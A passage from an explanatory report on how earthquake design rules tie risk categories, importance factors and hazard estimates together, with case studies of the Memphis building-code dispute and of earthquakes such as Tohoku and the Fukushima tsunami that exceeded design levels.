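American codes now put every building into one of four consequence classes, which they call risk categories. The category determines the importance factor, by which the designer multiplies the earthquake force. Fiveable, a study-guide publisher, lists the factors and typical buildings for each category. ideCAD, which makes structural design software, gives the chance of collapse that the 2016 edition of ASCE 7 allows if the mapped shaking occurs.

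| Risk category | Typical buildings | Importance factor | Tolerated chance of collapse at the mapped shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Farm buildings, storage sheds | 1.0 | 10% |
| II | Homes, offices | 1.0 | 10% |
| III | Schools, large assembly halls | 1.25 | 5% |
| IV | Hospitals, fire stations | 1.5 | 2.5% |

A short calculation shows how the last two columns are related. Suppose a building's capacity follows the lognormal curve described earlier, now with a standard deviation of 0.6, the value in recent editions of ASCE 7. An ordinary building has a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking, which puts that shaking 1.28 standard deviations below the median capacity. If designing for 1.5 times the force raises the capacity by the same factor, the distance grows to 1.28 + ln(1.5)/0.6, or 1.96 standard deviations, and the chance of collapse falls to 2.5%. With a factor of 1.25, the chance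 is 4.9%.

The assumption that extra strength raises capacity in proportion is the weak step, because a stronger frame with poor joints may still fail at the joints. ideCAD describes the tolerated percentages as notional values that express the code committee's intent and have not been validated by experience or in-depth analysis.

The importance factor also reduces risk less in some places than in others. On a power-law hazard curve with steepness k, raising capacity by a factor of 1.5 divides the yearly rate of collapse by 1.5^k. If a hospital starts with a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, its risk falls to about 0.3% where the curve is steep (k = 3) but only to about 0.7% where it is flatter (k = 1), as is often the case where large earthquakes are rare.

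Codes avoid this problem for wind and snow by setting a separate load for each category. The International Code Council's *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024) lists wind speeds with a 700-year return period for Category II and a 1,700-year return period for Category III. For snow, STRUCTURE magazine (2022) describes maps calculated to give each category its own target reliability, which removes the need for an importance factor. The same approach for earthquakes would require designing hospitals for still rarer shaking, and estimates of rare shaking are the least certain part of the hazard curve.

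### An office and a hospital on the same site

The risk category also feeds into a second classification, the seismic design category, which runs from A to F. It governs which structural systems the designer may use and how carefully the builder must reinforce them. The designer looks it up from the risk category and the design value, which is two-thirds of the mapped shaking after an adjustment for soil. ideCAD's *Seismic Design Category (SDC) per ASCE 7-16 §11.6* gives these boundaries for short-period shaking:

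| Short-period design value | Risk categories I–III | Risk category IV |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.167g | A | A |
| 0.167g to below 0.33g | B | C |
| 0.33g to below 0.50g | C | D |
| 0.50g and above | D | D |

A similar table covers shaking with a period of one second, which matters more for taller buildings, and a building takes the more severe of the two resulting categories. According to Bentley's *Seismic Design Category (Section 11.6)*, buildings at the most hazardous sites, where the mapped one-second value reaches 0.75g, go into category E, or F if they belong to risk category IV.

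Suppose a site has a short-period design value of 0.40g and the one-second table doesn't put either building below in a more severe design category. An office there is in category C and a hospital is in category D. If both have reinforced concrete frames, the office may use what ASCE 7 calls an intermediate moment frame, while the hospital needs a special one. A special frame has closely spaced steel hoops that hold the concrete in its columns together. Its columns must also be stronger than the beams that meet them, so that the beams bend and absorb energy before a column fails.

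Oddly, the hospital's design force can be slightly lower than the office's. For a short building, ASCE 7 gives the horizontal force V as a share of the building's weight W:

V/W = S_DS × I / R

S_DS is the short-period design value in units of g, I is the importance factor, and R reduces the required strength for frames that can bend without breaking. R is 5 for the office's intermediate frame and 8 for the hospital's special frame. The office must resist a horizontal force of 0.40 × 1.0 / 5, or 8% of its weight, and the hospital 0.40 × 1.5 / 8, or 7.5%. With a special frame, the office would need to resist only 5%.

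Much of the hospital's added protection therefore comes from its reinforcement. Some comes from a limit on how far one floor may move sideways relative to the next, typically 1% of the storey height for a hospital and 2% for an office. To meet this limit, the hospital's designer may have to use a stiffer frame than the force alone would require. Essential equipment, such as an emergency generator, must still work after the shaking.

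Severity does not change the letter at the top and bottom of the short-period table. Both buildings are in D at 0.60g and in A at 0.10g. A school gets the same letter as a storage shed at every level of shaking, so its extra protection has to come from its importance factor and a tighter limit on movement.

### California's matrix for dams

California's dam regulator, the Division of Safety of Dams, bases its design requirements on scenario earthquakes but allows for how active the fault is. Its method, set out in Fraser and Howard's *Guidelines for Use of the Consequence-Hazard Matrix* (2002), starts with the largest earthquake that the controlling fault could produce, at the fault's closest distance to the dam. Dam engineers call this the maximum credible earthquake. The Bureau of Reclamation points out in *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2019) that the term is easily confused with "maximum considered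 earthquake", which building codes use for a level of shaking.

The matrix then determines whether the dam must withstand the median (50th-percentile) or the 84th-percentile shaking from that earthquake. One axis is the harm a failure would do, measured by a score the Division already used to set spillway capacity and inspection frequency. The other is the fault's slip rate.

| Consequence (score) | Slip of 9 mm a year or more | 1.1–8.9 mm | 0.1–1.0 mm | Below 0.1 mm |
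|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (31–36) | 84th | 84th | 84th | 50th to 84th |
| High (19–30) | 84th | 84th | 50th to 84th | 50th to 84th |
| Moderate (7–18) | 84th | 50th to 84th | 50th to 84th | 50th |
| Low (0–6) | 50th | 50th | 50th | 50th |

The choice of percentile matters a good deal. For a magnitude 6¼ earthquake that Fraser and Howard use elsewhere in the guidelines, the 84th-percentile shaking is 0.25g, two-thirds higher than the median of 0.15g.

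The Division had previously relied on scenarios alone. Its geologists tested the results by calculating hazard curves for 30 dam sites. Near the fastest-slipping faults, the median scenario shaking had a return period of only a few hundred years. In the Sierra foothills, where faults slip very slowly, the return period of the 84th-percentile shaking often exceeded 20,000 years. The same rule had therefore been much stricter in some places than in others. Some engineers had wrongly assumed that a scenario was always the more cautious method.

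Slip rate corrects some of this without requiring a recurrence rate. It is a coarse substitute because one slip rate can fit several recurrence rates, as at Dawson City, and because the two middle classes each span a factor of about eight to ten. But it is often the measure geologists have. Handfelt, Wong and colleagues (2010) used slip rates in *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for Design of San Vicente Dam Raise* because the recurrence rates of many faults in southern California were poorly understood or unknown.

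Where the matrix allows a range, the Division uses a hazard curve and engineering judgement to choose within it. The East Bay Municipal Utility District's *Development of Site-Specific Ground Motions* analyses one such case, the district's Camanche Dam in the westernmost Sierra foothills. The controlling earthquake source is the Foothills Fault System, 13.5 kilometres away at its closest. Engineers estimated that it could produce a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, but it slips less than 0.05 millimetres a year. The matrix allowed anything from the median to the 84th percentile of ground motion. The district chose the 84th because a failure could kill people and because it considered uninterrupted service from the reservoir critical.

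The result was a peak acceleration of 0.29g. The district's hazard curve gave that shaking a return period of about 38,000 years, or roughly a 0.13% chance of exceedance in 50 years. The design shaking for many other California dams has a return period of a few thousand years or less. The district acknowledged that its choice was very conservative. It also checked the dam against a magnitude 7.9 earthquake on the San Andreas fault, 140 kilometres away, which people might consider more likely. The hazard curve did not change the district's decision, but it showed how conservative that decision was.

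Engineers also need a fault on which to place a scenario earthquake. At San Vicente Dam, near San Diego, Handfelt and colleagues found that most of the hazard came from background earthquakes with no known fault. With the newest ground-motion models of the time, the stronger of two scenarios on known faults gave only 0.18g. The design team therefore added a requirement of 0.27g, taken from a hazard curve at a return period of 3,000 years.

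For such sites, Fraser and Howard's guidelines set a minimum earthquake of magnitude 6¼ on an unrecognised local fault. The minimum ground acceleration is 0.15g to 0.25g, usually 0.15g for an existing dam and 0.20g for a new one, with higher values where the consequences of failure or the local rate of earthquakes justify them. This modest allowance for an unidentified danger works because engineers know roughly how large an earthquake can be without leaving a recognisable fault at the surface.

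### Nuclear facilities: severity sets the target

American nuclear rules set an acceptable chance of failure based on severity, and designers then use a full hazard curve to meet it. The standard ANSI/ANS-2.26 puts each structure, system and component into one of five seismic design categories according to the unmitigated consequences of its failure. These categories are numbered and depend only on severity, whereas the lettered categories for ordinary buildings also depend on shaking. The Department of Energy applies the scheme to its own nuclear facilities through its standard DOE-STD-1020.

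When engineers assign a category to a tank of radioactive liquid in a room with filtered ventilation, they assume that the filters do not work. A designer therefore cannot get a lower category by pointing to another safeguard, which the same earthquake might also disable.

The designer must also decide how much damage is acceptable. ANSI/ANS-2.26 defines four limit states, from large permanent distortion just short of collapse to essentially no damage. A wall that only has to stay standing can have a more lenient limit state than a tank that must not leak, even if both belong to the same category.

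For categories 1 and 2, designers mostly follow ordinary building codes. For the others, a companion standard, ASCE/SEI 43, sets a target for the yearly chance of exceeding the limit state: one in 10,000 for category 3, one in 25,000 for category 4 and one in 100,000 for category 5. In category 5, the designer reads the 10,000-year shaking from the hazard curve and multiplies it by a factor of at least 1:

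factor = 0.6 × A^0.8

A is the ratio by which shaking increases when it becomes ten times rarer. For a power-law curve with k = 3, A is about 2.2 and the factor is 1.1. With k = 2, A is about 3.2 and the factor is 1.5. The factor is larger where the hazard curve is flatter, whereas the importance factor for ordinary buildings does not account for the curve's slope. But the designer needs to know that slope at return periods of 10,000 years and more, and an error in the recurrence rate can directly affect the design.

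None of these systems needs a recurrence rate to decide which consequence class a structure belongs to. They differ in how much they rely on one afterwards:

| Rule | What severity determines | Information about earthquake frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Field Act | How strictly the state checks the work | None |
| Dam matrix | The percentile of the scenario shaking | Four classes of slip rate, with a hazard curve as a check |
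| Building code | The importance factor and, with the shaking, the design category | Full hazard curve, except where the scenario cap applies |
| Nuclear standards, categories 3–5 | The target chance of failure | Full hazard curve, including its slope |

### What happens at the boundaries

In any system of classes, a small change in an input near a boundary can make a large difference. An office with a design value of 0.49g is in category C and may have an intermediate concrete frame, but at 0.50g it is in category D and needs a special concrete frame. The difference in shaking is 2%, far less than the uncertainty in the hazard curve. A routine revision of the hazard model can move a whole town into a different category even though the local faults have not changed.

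Even finding the boundary between categories can be difficult. The residential code has its own maps of design categories for houses, on which FEMA draws boundaries at 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 and 125% of g. FEMA's *Introduction to 2024 Seismic Design Maps* (2024) warns that the county lines on the printed maps are detailed enough to assign a category in some locations but not all.

Uncertain slip rates cause a similar problem for dams. Handfelt and colleagues' preferred rate for the La Nacion fault, near San Vicente, is 0.05 millimetres a year, but their upper estimate of 0.10 falls in the next class of the matrix. For a dam with extreme consequences, moving to that class would make the 84th percentile compulsory instead of optional. Fraser and Howard let owners commission field studies of slip rates, and when a fault's rate is close to a class boundary, the owner has a financial reason to hope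 for the lower figure.

The "50th to 84th" cells soften many of these steps by leaving the decision to judgement, so two owners with similar dams may face different requirements. One abrupt step remains on the consequence axis. Near a fault that slips 9 millimetres a year or more, a dam with a score of 6 needs to withstand only the median shaking, while a dam with a score of 7 must withstand the 84th percentile. That one point can increase the design shaking by about two-thirds, whereas a probability-weighted rule would raise the requirement gradually as the possible harm increased.

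## Memphis: designing for an earthquake whose rate is disputed

Memphis, Tennessee, lies close to the southern end of the New Madrid seismic zone, where a series of large earthquakes struck in the winter of 1811–12. None of that size has struck there since. Under the national maps that followed the 1997 change, Memphis must nonetheless prepare for shaking about as strong as in parts of coastal California. That requirement depends heavily on how often earthquakes like those of 1811–12 are likely to recur. Seismologists disagree about the rate, but the city still had to choose a building code.

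### The evidence on recurrence

Earthquakes in 1811–12 collapsed log cabins in the small town of New Madrid, Missouri, and knocked down chimneys in St. Louis. Seismometers did not yet exist, so seismologists estimate the magnitudes from reports of damage like this. One study in the 1990s put the largest at about 8, while another in 2000 put them in the low 7s. For its 2002 maps, USGS handled the disagreement with a logic tree that gave half the weight to magnitude 7.7, 15% to magnitude 8.0 and the rest to smaller values, according to *Comment on “How Can Seismic Hazard around the New Madrid Seismic Zone”* (Wang, Shi and Kiefer, 2005).

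Older earthquakes left sand blows, which are deposits that form when violent shaking forces buried sand and water to the surface. Geologists have found prehistoric sand blows similar in size to those of 1811–12 and spread over the same area. They date them to clusters of earthquakes around AD 1450, AD 900 and 2350 BC, with an uncertainty of 100 years or more even for the recent ones. The two most recent intervals, of about 360 and 550 years, are the basis for the usual estimate of one cluster every 500 years. The interval before those is more than 3,000 years. Including it raises the average to nearly 1,400 years, unless there were earthquakes in that interval whose traces have not been found.

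Satellite measurements suggest a lower rate. Newman, Stein and colleagues (1999), in *Slow Deformation and Lower Seismic Hazard at the New Madrid Seismic Zone*, used GPS to look for the slow ground movement that loads a fault before it breaks, and found little if any. They concluded that if the largest earthquakes of 1811–12 were magnitude 8, such earthquakes should be well over 2,500 years apart.

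As with the Tintina fault, one slip rate can fit either rare large earthquakes or more frequent smaller ones. At no more than 2 millimetres a year, say, five metres of slip takes at least 2,500 years to build up, but one metre can build up in 500. The GPS results and the sand blows are therefore compatible if the earthquakes were closer to magnitude 7 than 8, a possibility Newman and colleagues also raised. The 500-year interval would then still hold, but buildings would need to withstand weaker shaking.

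Seth Stein, a seismologist at Northwestern University and one of Newman's co-authors, later went further, arguing that Memphis was spending money on protection against a giant earthquake that would never come (Scientific American, *Is Money Wasted Preparing for a Major Midwest Quake?*). The GPS data alone can't establish that. The sand blows show that the zone has had repeated large earthquakes in the recent geological past, and a few years of measurements may not reveal how the faults behave over thousands of years.

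Even if the average interval between large earthquakes were agreed, the chance of one in the next 50 years would depend on whether they strike at random or at regular intervals. If they strike at random, once in 500 years on average, the chance is about 10%. USGS used this assumption for New Madrid. If they come at fairly regular intervals of 500 years, give or take 100, the zone is less than halfway through its cycle. In 2003 Stein, the Memphis engineer Joseph Tomasello and the geophysicist Andrew Newman calculated the chance on that basis as 0.4% or 0.01%, depending on the statistical distribution. Because they had only three dated sequences, they preferred to say only that the probability was below 10%.

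### How 2% in 50 years raises Memphis to Californian levels

The comparison between Memphis and California depends on which probability the map shows. RMS, a company that models catastrophe risk, compared USGS's 2008 maps at two probabilities. At 10% in 50 years, the hazard is significantly greater in the West, where many faults produce earthquakes at short intervals. At 2% in 50 years, New Madrid also stands out as a high-hazard zone. The short-period values at 2% were 1.29g near Memphis and 1.38g at the Bay Area site described earlier.

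Wang and colleagues, at the Kentucky Geological Survey, illustrate the reason with an example. They assumed a magnitude 7.7 earthquake every 500 years and a site 40 kilometres away, where the median peak acceleration is 0.36g. The right-hand column below adds a comparable calculation for San Francisco, which assumes a magnitude 7.8 earthquake every 250 years and a site 15 kilometres away. It uses a median of 0.34g, the middle of the range Wang and colleagues quote for that earthquake and distance, and assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale.

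| Return period of the shaking | Site near New Madrid | Site in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.05g | 0.34g |
| 1,000 years | 0.36g | 0.48g |
| 2,500 years | 0.59g | 0.65g |

Near New Madrid, the 500-year level of shaking is so low that practically every large earthquake exceeds it, while only a fifth exceed the 2,500-year level. The 2,500-year level is twelve times the 500-year level there, but less than twice the 500-year level in San Francisco. This example leaves out smaller earthquakes, which would raise the 500-year level near New Madrid somewhat.

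The same curve shows how much the disputed rate matters. If the large earthquake comes every 1,000 years instead of every 500, the 2,500-year shaking falls from 0.59g to about 0.42g. If it comes every 2,500 years, the shaking drops back to 0.05g and other earthquakes determine the design. Using a different ground-motion model, Wang and colleagues calculated 84th-percentile shaking of 0.64g at the same distance. This scenario value does not depend on the rate, and it is close to the 0.59g that the 2% rule requires if the 500-year interval is right.

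Arthur Frankel, a USGS seismologist who worked on the national maps, argued in 2004 that hazard near New Madrid can match or exceed San Francisco's at low probabilities because large New Madrid earthquakes should shake the ground harder. Midwestern rock transmits seismic energy more efficiently than California's. Wang and colleagues replied that much of the difference came from uncertainty. For a magnitude 7.7 earthquake 15 kilometres away, five models for the central United States gave median accelerations from 0.69g to 1.20g, while four Californian models for a similar earthquake ranged from 0.30g to 0.38g. The central US models were also theoretical, with few recordings to check them against.

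USGS used a standard deviation of 0.75 for peak acceleration near New Madrid. In the 500-year example, that value gives 2,500-year shaking of 0.68g. A standard deviation of 0.38, which Frankel used in his comparison, gives 0.50g. Both arguments can be correct, because stronger median shaking and wider scatter each raise the hazard curve. But the wider scatter means that Memphis must build more strongly partly because seismologists know less about its earthquakes.

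Reports from the 1811–12 earthquakes provide a limited check on the USGS hazard maps. Residents of St. Louis described rattling windows, fallen chimneys and a few "split" stone houses. Stein, Tomasello and Newman noted that this implied weaker shaking than the maps predicted there, and inferred that the maps probably overstated the hazard in Memphis as well. However, a map of 2,500-year shaking should, at most sites, show stronger shaking than a typical large earthquake produces, so one mild result in St. Louis isn't enough to refute it.

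### The dispute over cost

In 2003, Stein, Tomasello and Newman objected to Memphis's plan to adopt the 2000 International Building Code, which used the 2% maps. Builders in the Memphis area spent about $2 billion a year, and they estimated that the new code could add 10% or more, or upwards of $200 million. FEMA put the area's average earthquake losses at only $17 million a year. As a share of building value, these losses were between a fifth and a tenth of those in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The critics accepted that the code might eventually save a few lives a year, but argued that spending the same money on flu shots, defibrillators or safer highways could save more. They suggested keeping Memphis's existing code or designing for 500-year shaking instead.

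Some of USGS's own guidance was consistent with this. A 2002 fact sheet suggested that a bridge designer would use the map for 2% in 50 years, while a home builder would more likely use the one for 10%. The national code, however, based its requirements for both homes and hospitals on the 2% map.

Frankel responded in *Comment on “Should Memphis build for California's earthquakes?”* (2003), and lecture notes from Michigan Tech summarise his view that the cost-benefit analysis was unrealistic. He objected more specifically in *The balance* (2008), part of an exchange with Tomasello after Memphis had amended its code. Non-essential ten-storey buildings, he wrote, could now have 45% less design strength than under the code Memphis used until 2005. This level was substantially below the median shaking he expected from a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes, and below the intensity that people in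 Memphis reported in 1843, when a magnitude 6 earthquake struck Marked Tree, Arkansas.

The 1843 comparison is harder for the critics to answer. Magnitude 6 earthquakes are much more common than magnitude 7 ones, so a building too weak to withstand a magnitude 6 is a concern even if the largest earthquakes never recur. The median comparison is a separate point about averages. If nearly all of FEMA's 17 million dollars a year comes from one earthquake every 500 years, that earthquake would cost about 8.5 billion dollars, not counting deaths.

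Tomasello pointed to California's hospitals as a warning. He estimated that complying with the state's earthquake law could cost them as much as 110 billion dollars, to avoid expected damage of 7.6 billion over 50 years. He also linked the law to hospital closures, which can also lead to deaths. But his 7.6 billion covers only damage to the hospitals, not harm to the patients inside or to the injured who would need treatment afterwards. Protecting these people is the main reason to hold hospitals to a higher standard.

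Later estimates of the extra construction cost differ widely. The trade magazine Pro Builder reported that stricter codes in Memphis could add 20–25% to the cost of a home. The Applied Technology Council's *Strategies to Encourage State and Local Adoption of Disaster-Resistant Codes and Standards* (2015) cites a study, funded by the federal standards agency NIST, that compared costs and benefits in selected regions and found a drastic reduction in risk for a very low increase in building costs. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that seismic provisions could save $12 for every dollar spent, according to Architect's *Investing in Resilience Pays Off More Than Thought, New NIBS Study Finds*, but that figure is national and the return varies a good deal from place to place.

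### The break-even recurrence rate

Comparing 200 million dollars with 17 million is misleading because the two figures cover different buildings. The 200 million would strengthen one year's new construction, which then stands for decades, while the 17 million is one year's loss across every building in the area.

A fairer comparison uses FEMA's loss ratio, which put estimated losses in Memphis at $388 a year per million dollars of building value. Over 50 years, that comes to $19,400, or 1.94% of the building's value. Tomasello used the same method for California's hospitals. Even if the new code prevented all earthquake damage, it would save less than 2% of construction costs, so a 10% premium would cost about five times what it saved.

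Expected losses rise roughly in proportion to the rate of large earthquakes, if those earthquakes cause most of the damage. The break-even interval is then

T = T₀ × 1.94 / c

where T₀ is the interval between large earthquakes that FEMA's estimate assumed and c is the extra construction cost in percent. FEMA relied on USGS maps from the 1990s, when scientists thought large New Madrid earthquakes were rarer than they later concluded, so the table gives results for two values of T₀.

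| Extra construction cost | Break-even interval if T₀ is 500 years | If T₀ is 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 years | 194 years |
| 5% | 194 years | 388 years |
| 2% | 485 years | 970 years |
| 1% | 970 years | 1,940 years |
| 0.5% | 1,940 years | 3,880 years |

The code pays for itself only if the average time between large earthquakes is shorter than the break-even interval shown. Estimates of that time are disputed and run from about 500 years to more than 2,500. At a premium of 10%, the break-even interval is shorter than every estimate, so the code costs more than it saves. At 1%, the break-even interval falls within the range of estimates, so whether the code pays for itself depends on which estimate is right.

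These figures leave out deaths. If the code eventually saved three lives a year, in line with the critics' "few", and each were valued at 5 million dollars, that would add 15 million dollars to the 17 million of annual losses and nearly double the break-even intervals. At a 10% premium they would still be only about 180 and 370 years, shorter than any of the disputed estimates. No code prevents all damage, though, and one that prevented half of the property losses would halve the savings on repairs. Discounting future savings at 3% a year would also roughly halve their value.

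The dispute over the earthquake rate therefore matters most if the premium is between about 0.4% and 4%. Above that range, the code is hard to justify financially for ordinary buildings at any of the disputed rates, and below it the code is worthwhile at most of them. The published premiums run from "very low" to 25%, so a better estimate of construction costs might have done more to settle the argument than a better estimate of the earthquake rate. It would also be quicker to get, because engineers can price a building in a few months, while seismologists may need centuries to observe another such earthquake.

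### What Memphis adopted

For several years, Memphis and surrounding Shelby County applied different codes to different buildings. Critical facilities had to meet the 2003 International Building Code, but most other structures could follow the 1999 Standard Building Code, according to the Applied Technology Council. The older code took its seismic rules from the 1991 NEHRP Provisions, which predate the move to 2% in 50 years. A hospital therefore had to allow for the rare earthquake, while an office did not. Officials could make this division, which resembles the one in USGS's fact sheet, without first agreeing on the earthquake rate.

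Local resistance was partly about who would benefit. The Council recorded the objection, among others, that a stronger building does not appraise for more, insure for less or qualify for a cheaper mortgage. An owner who expects to sell within ten years may see little return, even if the code would benefit the city over 50 years.

By October 2014 Memphis and Shelby County had adopted the 2012 International Building Code for buildings generally and the matching residential code for houses, with a local amendment to the residential code that offered reduced seismic requirements. The risk-targeted national maps in the 2012 code also cut design forces around New Madrid by up to 30%, and by about 20% for two-storey buildings in Memphis, according to NEHRP's *New “Risk-Targeted” Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012). Most of this reduction came from the new risk target, although updated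 hazard data contributed, so it did not mean that USGS had accepted the critics' view of the earthquake rate.

Memphis now uses the 2021 International Building Code with local amendments, according to the permit-information company Pulley. The American Planning Association records a separate local amendment that lets the city and county review buildings of three to six dwellings under the residential code, so the seismic rules for houses can now apply to some small apartment buildings. Tennessee moved its state code to the 2021 edition in April 2025, according to the State Fire Marshal's Office's *Code Adoption History* (2025). That edition refers to ASCE 7-16, but the state also lets designers take the mapped shaking from ASCE 7-22. An engineer working under the state code can therefore choose between two official estimates of the same hazard, neither of which uses USGS's 2023 model.

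## Earthquakes that exceeded the level designed for

The dispute in Memphis continues partly because the earthquake has not happened. Earthquakes much stronger than engineers had assumed have occurred at Tangshan and Wenchuan in China, at Christchurch in New Zealand and off the Tohoku coast of Japan.

### Tangshan, Wenchuan and Christchurch

On 28 July 1976, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 struck beneath Tangshan, an industrial city in northern China, and killed about 242,000 people by the official count. Chinese zoning had placed the city at intensity VI on a twelve-step scale of shaking, but the shaking reached XI. The zoning relied largely on historical earthquakes, and the records contained no destructive one centred on Tangshan. The code at the time required earthquake design only from intensity VII upwards, so the zoning error left most buildings with none.

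The magnitude 7.9 Wenchuan earthquake in Sichuan province killed more than 80,000 people in 2008. It broke the Longmenshan fault, where instruments had recorded few earthquakes. Stein, Geller and Liu attribute the low hazard on an earlier USGS map to the small number of recorded earthquakes (*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, 2012). On that map, the shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years was below 0.16g, a level at which they would expect little damage to buildings. China's own code used about 0.1g for the worst-hit towns.

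Other evidence suggested a higher hazard. The Tibetan plateau is pushing over the Sichuan basin along this fault, and GPS showed 1 to 3 millimetres of movement a year. That adds up to one to three metres of slip over 1,000 years, and geologists knew of no large earthquake there in roughly that time. Stein and colleagues compare the fault to the Wasatch in Utah, which moves at a similar rate and is also quiet today. However, geologists had found traces of earlier ruptures at the Wasatch.

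In September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake broke a fault near Christchurch that nobody had recognised. In February 2011, a magnitude 6.3 aftershock struck close to the city and killed 185 people, more than half of them in one office building with serious design faults. The building code was based on a 500-year acceleration of roughly 0.22g, and instruments in the city centre recorded about twice that. According to Stein and colleagues, the ground motion was much stronger than the hazard map predicted for the next 10,000 years.

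Part of the problem was that classical hazard analysis counts only the largest earthquake in each cluster, as Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023) explain in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*. It therefore leaves out damaging aftershocks, even those that do more harm than the earthquake before them.

### Tohoku: the expected earthquake was too small

Japanese seismologists had studied the Tohoku coast closely. A government committee had estimated a 99% probability that an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 would strike off Miyagi prefecture within 30 years, and many towns had sea walls up to 10 metres high. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of magnitude 9 struck, releasing about 150 times as much energy. Its tsunami went over the walls, left more than 19,000 people dead or missing and caused at least 200 billion dollars of damage.

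The national hazard map was also wrong about the shaking. Its 2010 version gave parts of this coast less than a 0.1% chance of strong shaking (level "6-lower" on the Japanese scale) in 30 years, or about once in 30,000 years, but shaking that strong occurred within two years.

The committee may well have been right that a magnitude 7.5 earthquake was coming, but it underestimated how large an earthquake could be. It had divided the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan, into segments that could each produce an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8. It assumed that the segments would not break together, but five of them did in 2011.

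A 1980 study by the seismologists Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori supported that assumption. They compared the largest known earthquakes at the world's subduction zones, where one plate sinks beneath another, and found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moved faster than 50 millimetres a year. This made physical sense because a young plate is more buoyant and should press harder against the plate above. The plate off Tohoku was too old to produce a magnitude 9 earthquake under this theory.

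But the world has fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake per decade, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. For most subduction zones, the largest known earthquake was only the largest in a short record. The theory failed in 2004, when a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the predicted maximum was about magnitude 8. By 2008, some researchers had concluded that many subduction zones, perhaps all, could produce a magnitude 9. The Japanese map of 2010 did not yet reflect this.

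Local evidence also gave enough reason to question the upper limit. In 2001, geologists led by Koji Minoura had published evidence of a large tsunami on this coast in 869, and other large tsunamis had struck in 1896 and 1933. Some villages had stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain point. GPS data showed strain building up faster than the committee's model implied. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence would not have shown how large the next earthquake would be or when it would come.

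The sea walls also affected how people behaved. Kamaishi's $1.6 billion breakwater collapsed when the tsunami struck. Many of the 935 people who died in the city could have left after the warning but stayed because they believed they were safe.

### The Fukushima plant

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on the same coast. Its designers in the 1960s allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the 1960 Chilean tsunami at a nearby port. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised its estimate of the maximum tsunami height to 6.1 metres. Terra Daily reports that this number seems to have come from low-resolution studies of magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, although earthquakes of up to magnitude 8.6 had been recorded on that coast. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, TEPCO reassessed the plant's safety using a height of 5.7 metres, according to USC, the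 tsunami researcher Costas Synolakis's university.

By then TEPCO had calculated much higher waves. Two sets of calculations in 2008, using different data sources, suggested that a tsunami could exceed 8.4 metres and possibly 10. The highest result is most often quoted as 15.7 metres. The difference between 6 and 10 metres was critical because the plant's backup generators stood in a basement and at 10 and 13 metres above sea level. The actual tsunami was about 13 metres high.

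TEPCO describes one of the 2008 exercises as an internal trial to help it decide how to handle an opinion that the government's earthquake research headquarters published in 2002. The trial used the 1896 tsunami, which started further north, as its model. After the disaster, a spokesman defended the decision not to act on the result, saying that the trial assumed "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". No such tsunami had started off Fukushima before, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*.

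TEPCO had some grounds for confidence, because in 2007 and 2008 it compared its own figure with tsunami heights derived from the work of two prefectures, and neither was higher. But this was reassuring only if the prefectures had considered a large enough earthquake. The lack of a known earlier tsunami from that part of the trench was also weak evidence of safety, since the written record was short and geologists had already found traces of the 869 tsunami further north.

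The tsunami cut off backup power at five of the six reactors. Fuel melted in three of them, and the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres. One generator at reactor 6 kept running, and workers used it to supply reactor 5 through a line that TEPCO had installed nearly a decade earlier, according to a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That line was useful whatever the height of the wave, whereas a sea wall helps much less once water comes over it. An IAEA mission in 2011 found that the plant had too few layers of defence against tsunamis.

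Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, blame the accident on a series of engineering and regulatory failures. Carnegie Endowment (2012) agrees, arguing that TEPCO and the regulator might have foreseen such a tsunami if they had followed international best practice. According to a summary by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, the IAEA later found that TEPCO took no interim measures after the higher estimates and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly. These judgements are easier to make in hindsight, but the Onagawa plant met a tsunami of about the same height and survived almost undamaged, largely because its builders had chosen higher ground.

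A rough calculation suggests that TEPCO did not need a good estimate of the probability of a large tsunami to justify waterproofing its backup power. Suppose the work would have cost 100 million dollars (an invented figure) and prevented a loss of 200 billion. The break-even probability is one in 2,000 over the remaining life of the plant. One comparable tsunami in the roughly 1,100 years since 869 implies a chance of nearly 3% in 30 years, about 50 times the break-even figure. Even if only one such tsunami in ten would have reached the generators, the work would have been worth the cost.

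TEPCO based its design height on a scenario earthquake, and the probabilistic method for tsunamis was still under development. Using a scenario avoided the kind of dispute that divided Memphis, but somebody still had to decide what the worst earthquake was, and the people who did relied on a short record. A design based on consequences has this weakness whenever the "largest credible event" is only the largest one on record.

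### Whether such earthquakes discredit hazard maps

Stein and colleagues think that hazard maps often fail because of wrong physics, wrong assumptions about particular faults, missing data or bad luck. They think there have been too many surprises for luck to explain them all. Robert Geller, one of the three, had gone further in 2011. He pointed out that the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 struck places with relatively low probabilities on the national map. He wanted Japan to discard the map and the methods behind it.

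Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, responded to Geller's article and to an earlier opinion piece by Stein's group. They objected that the critics had confused where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground shakes, which is what a hazard map estimates. Deaths are an even less direct test of a map, because they also depend on how many people live nearby and in what buildings.

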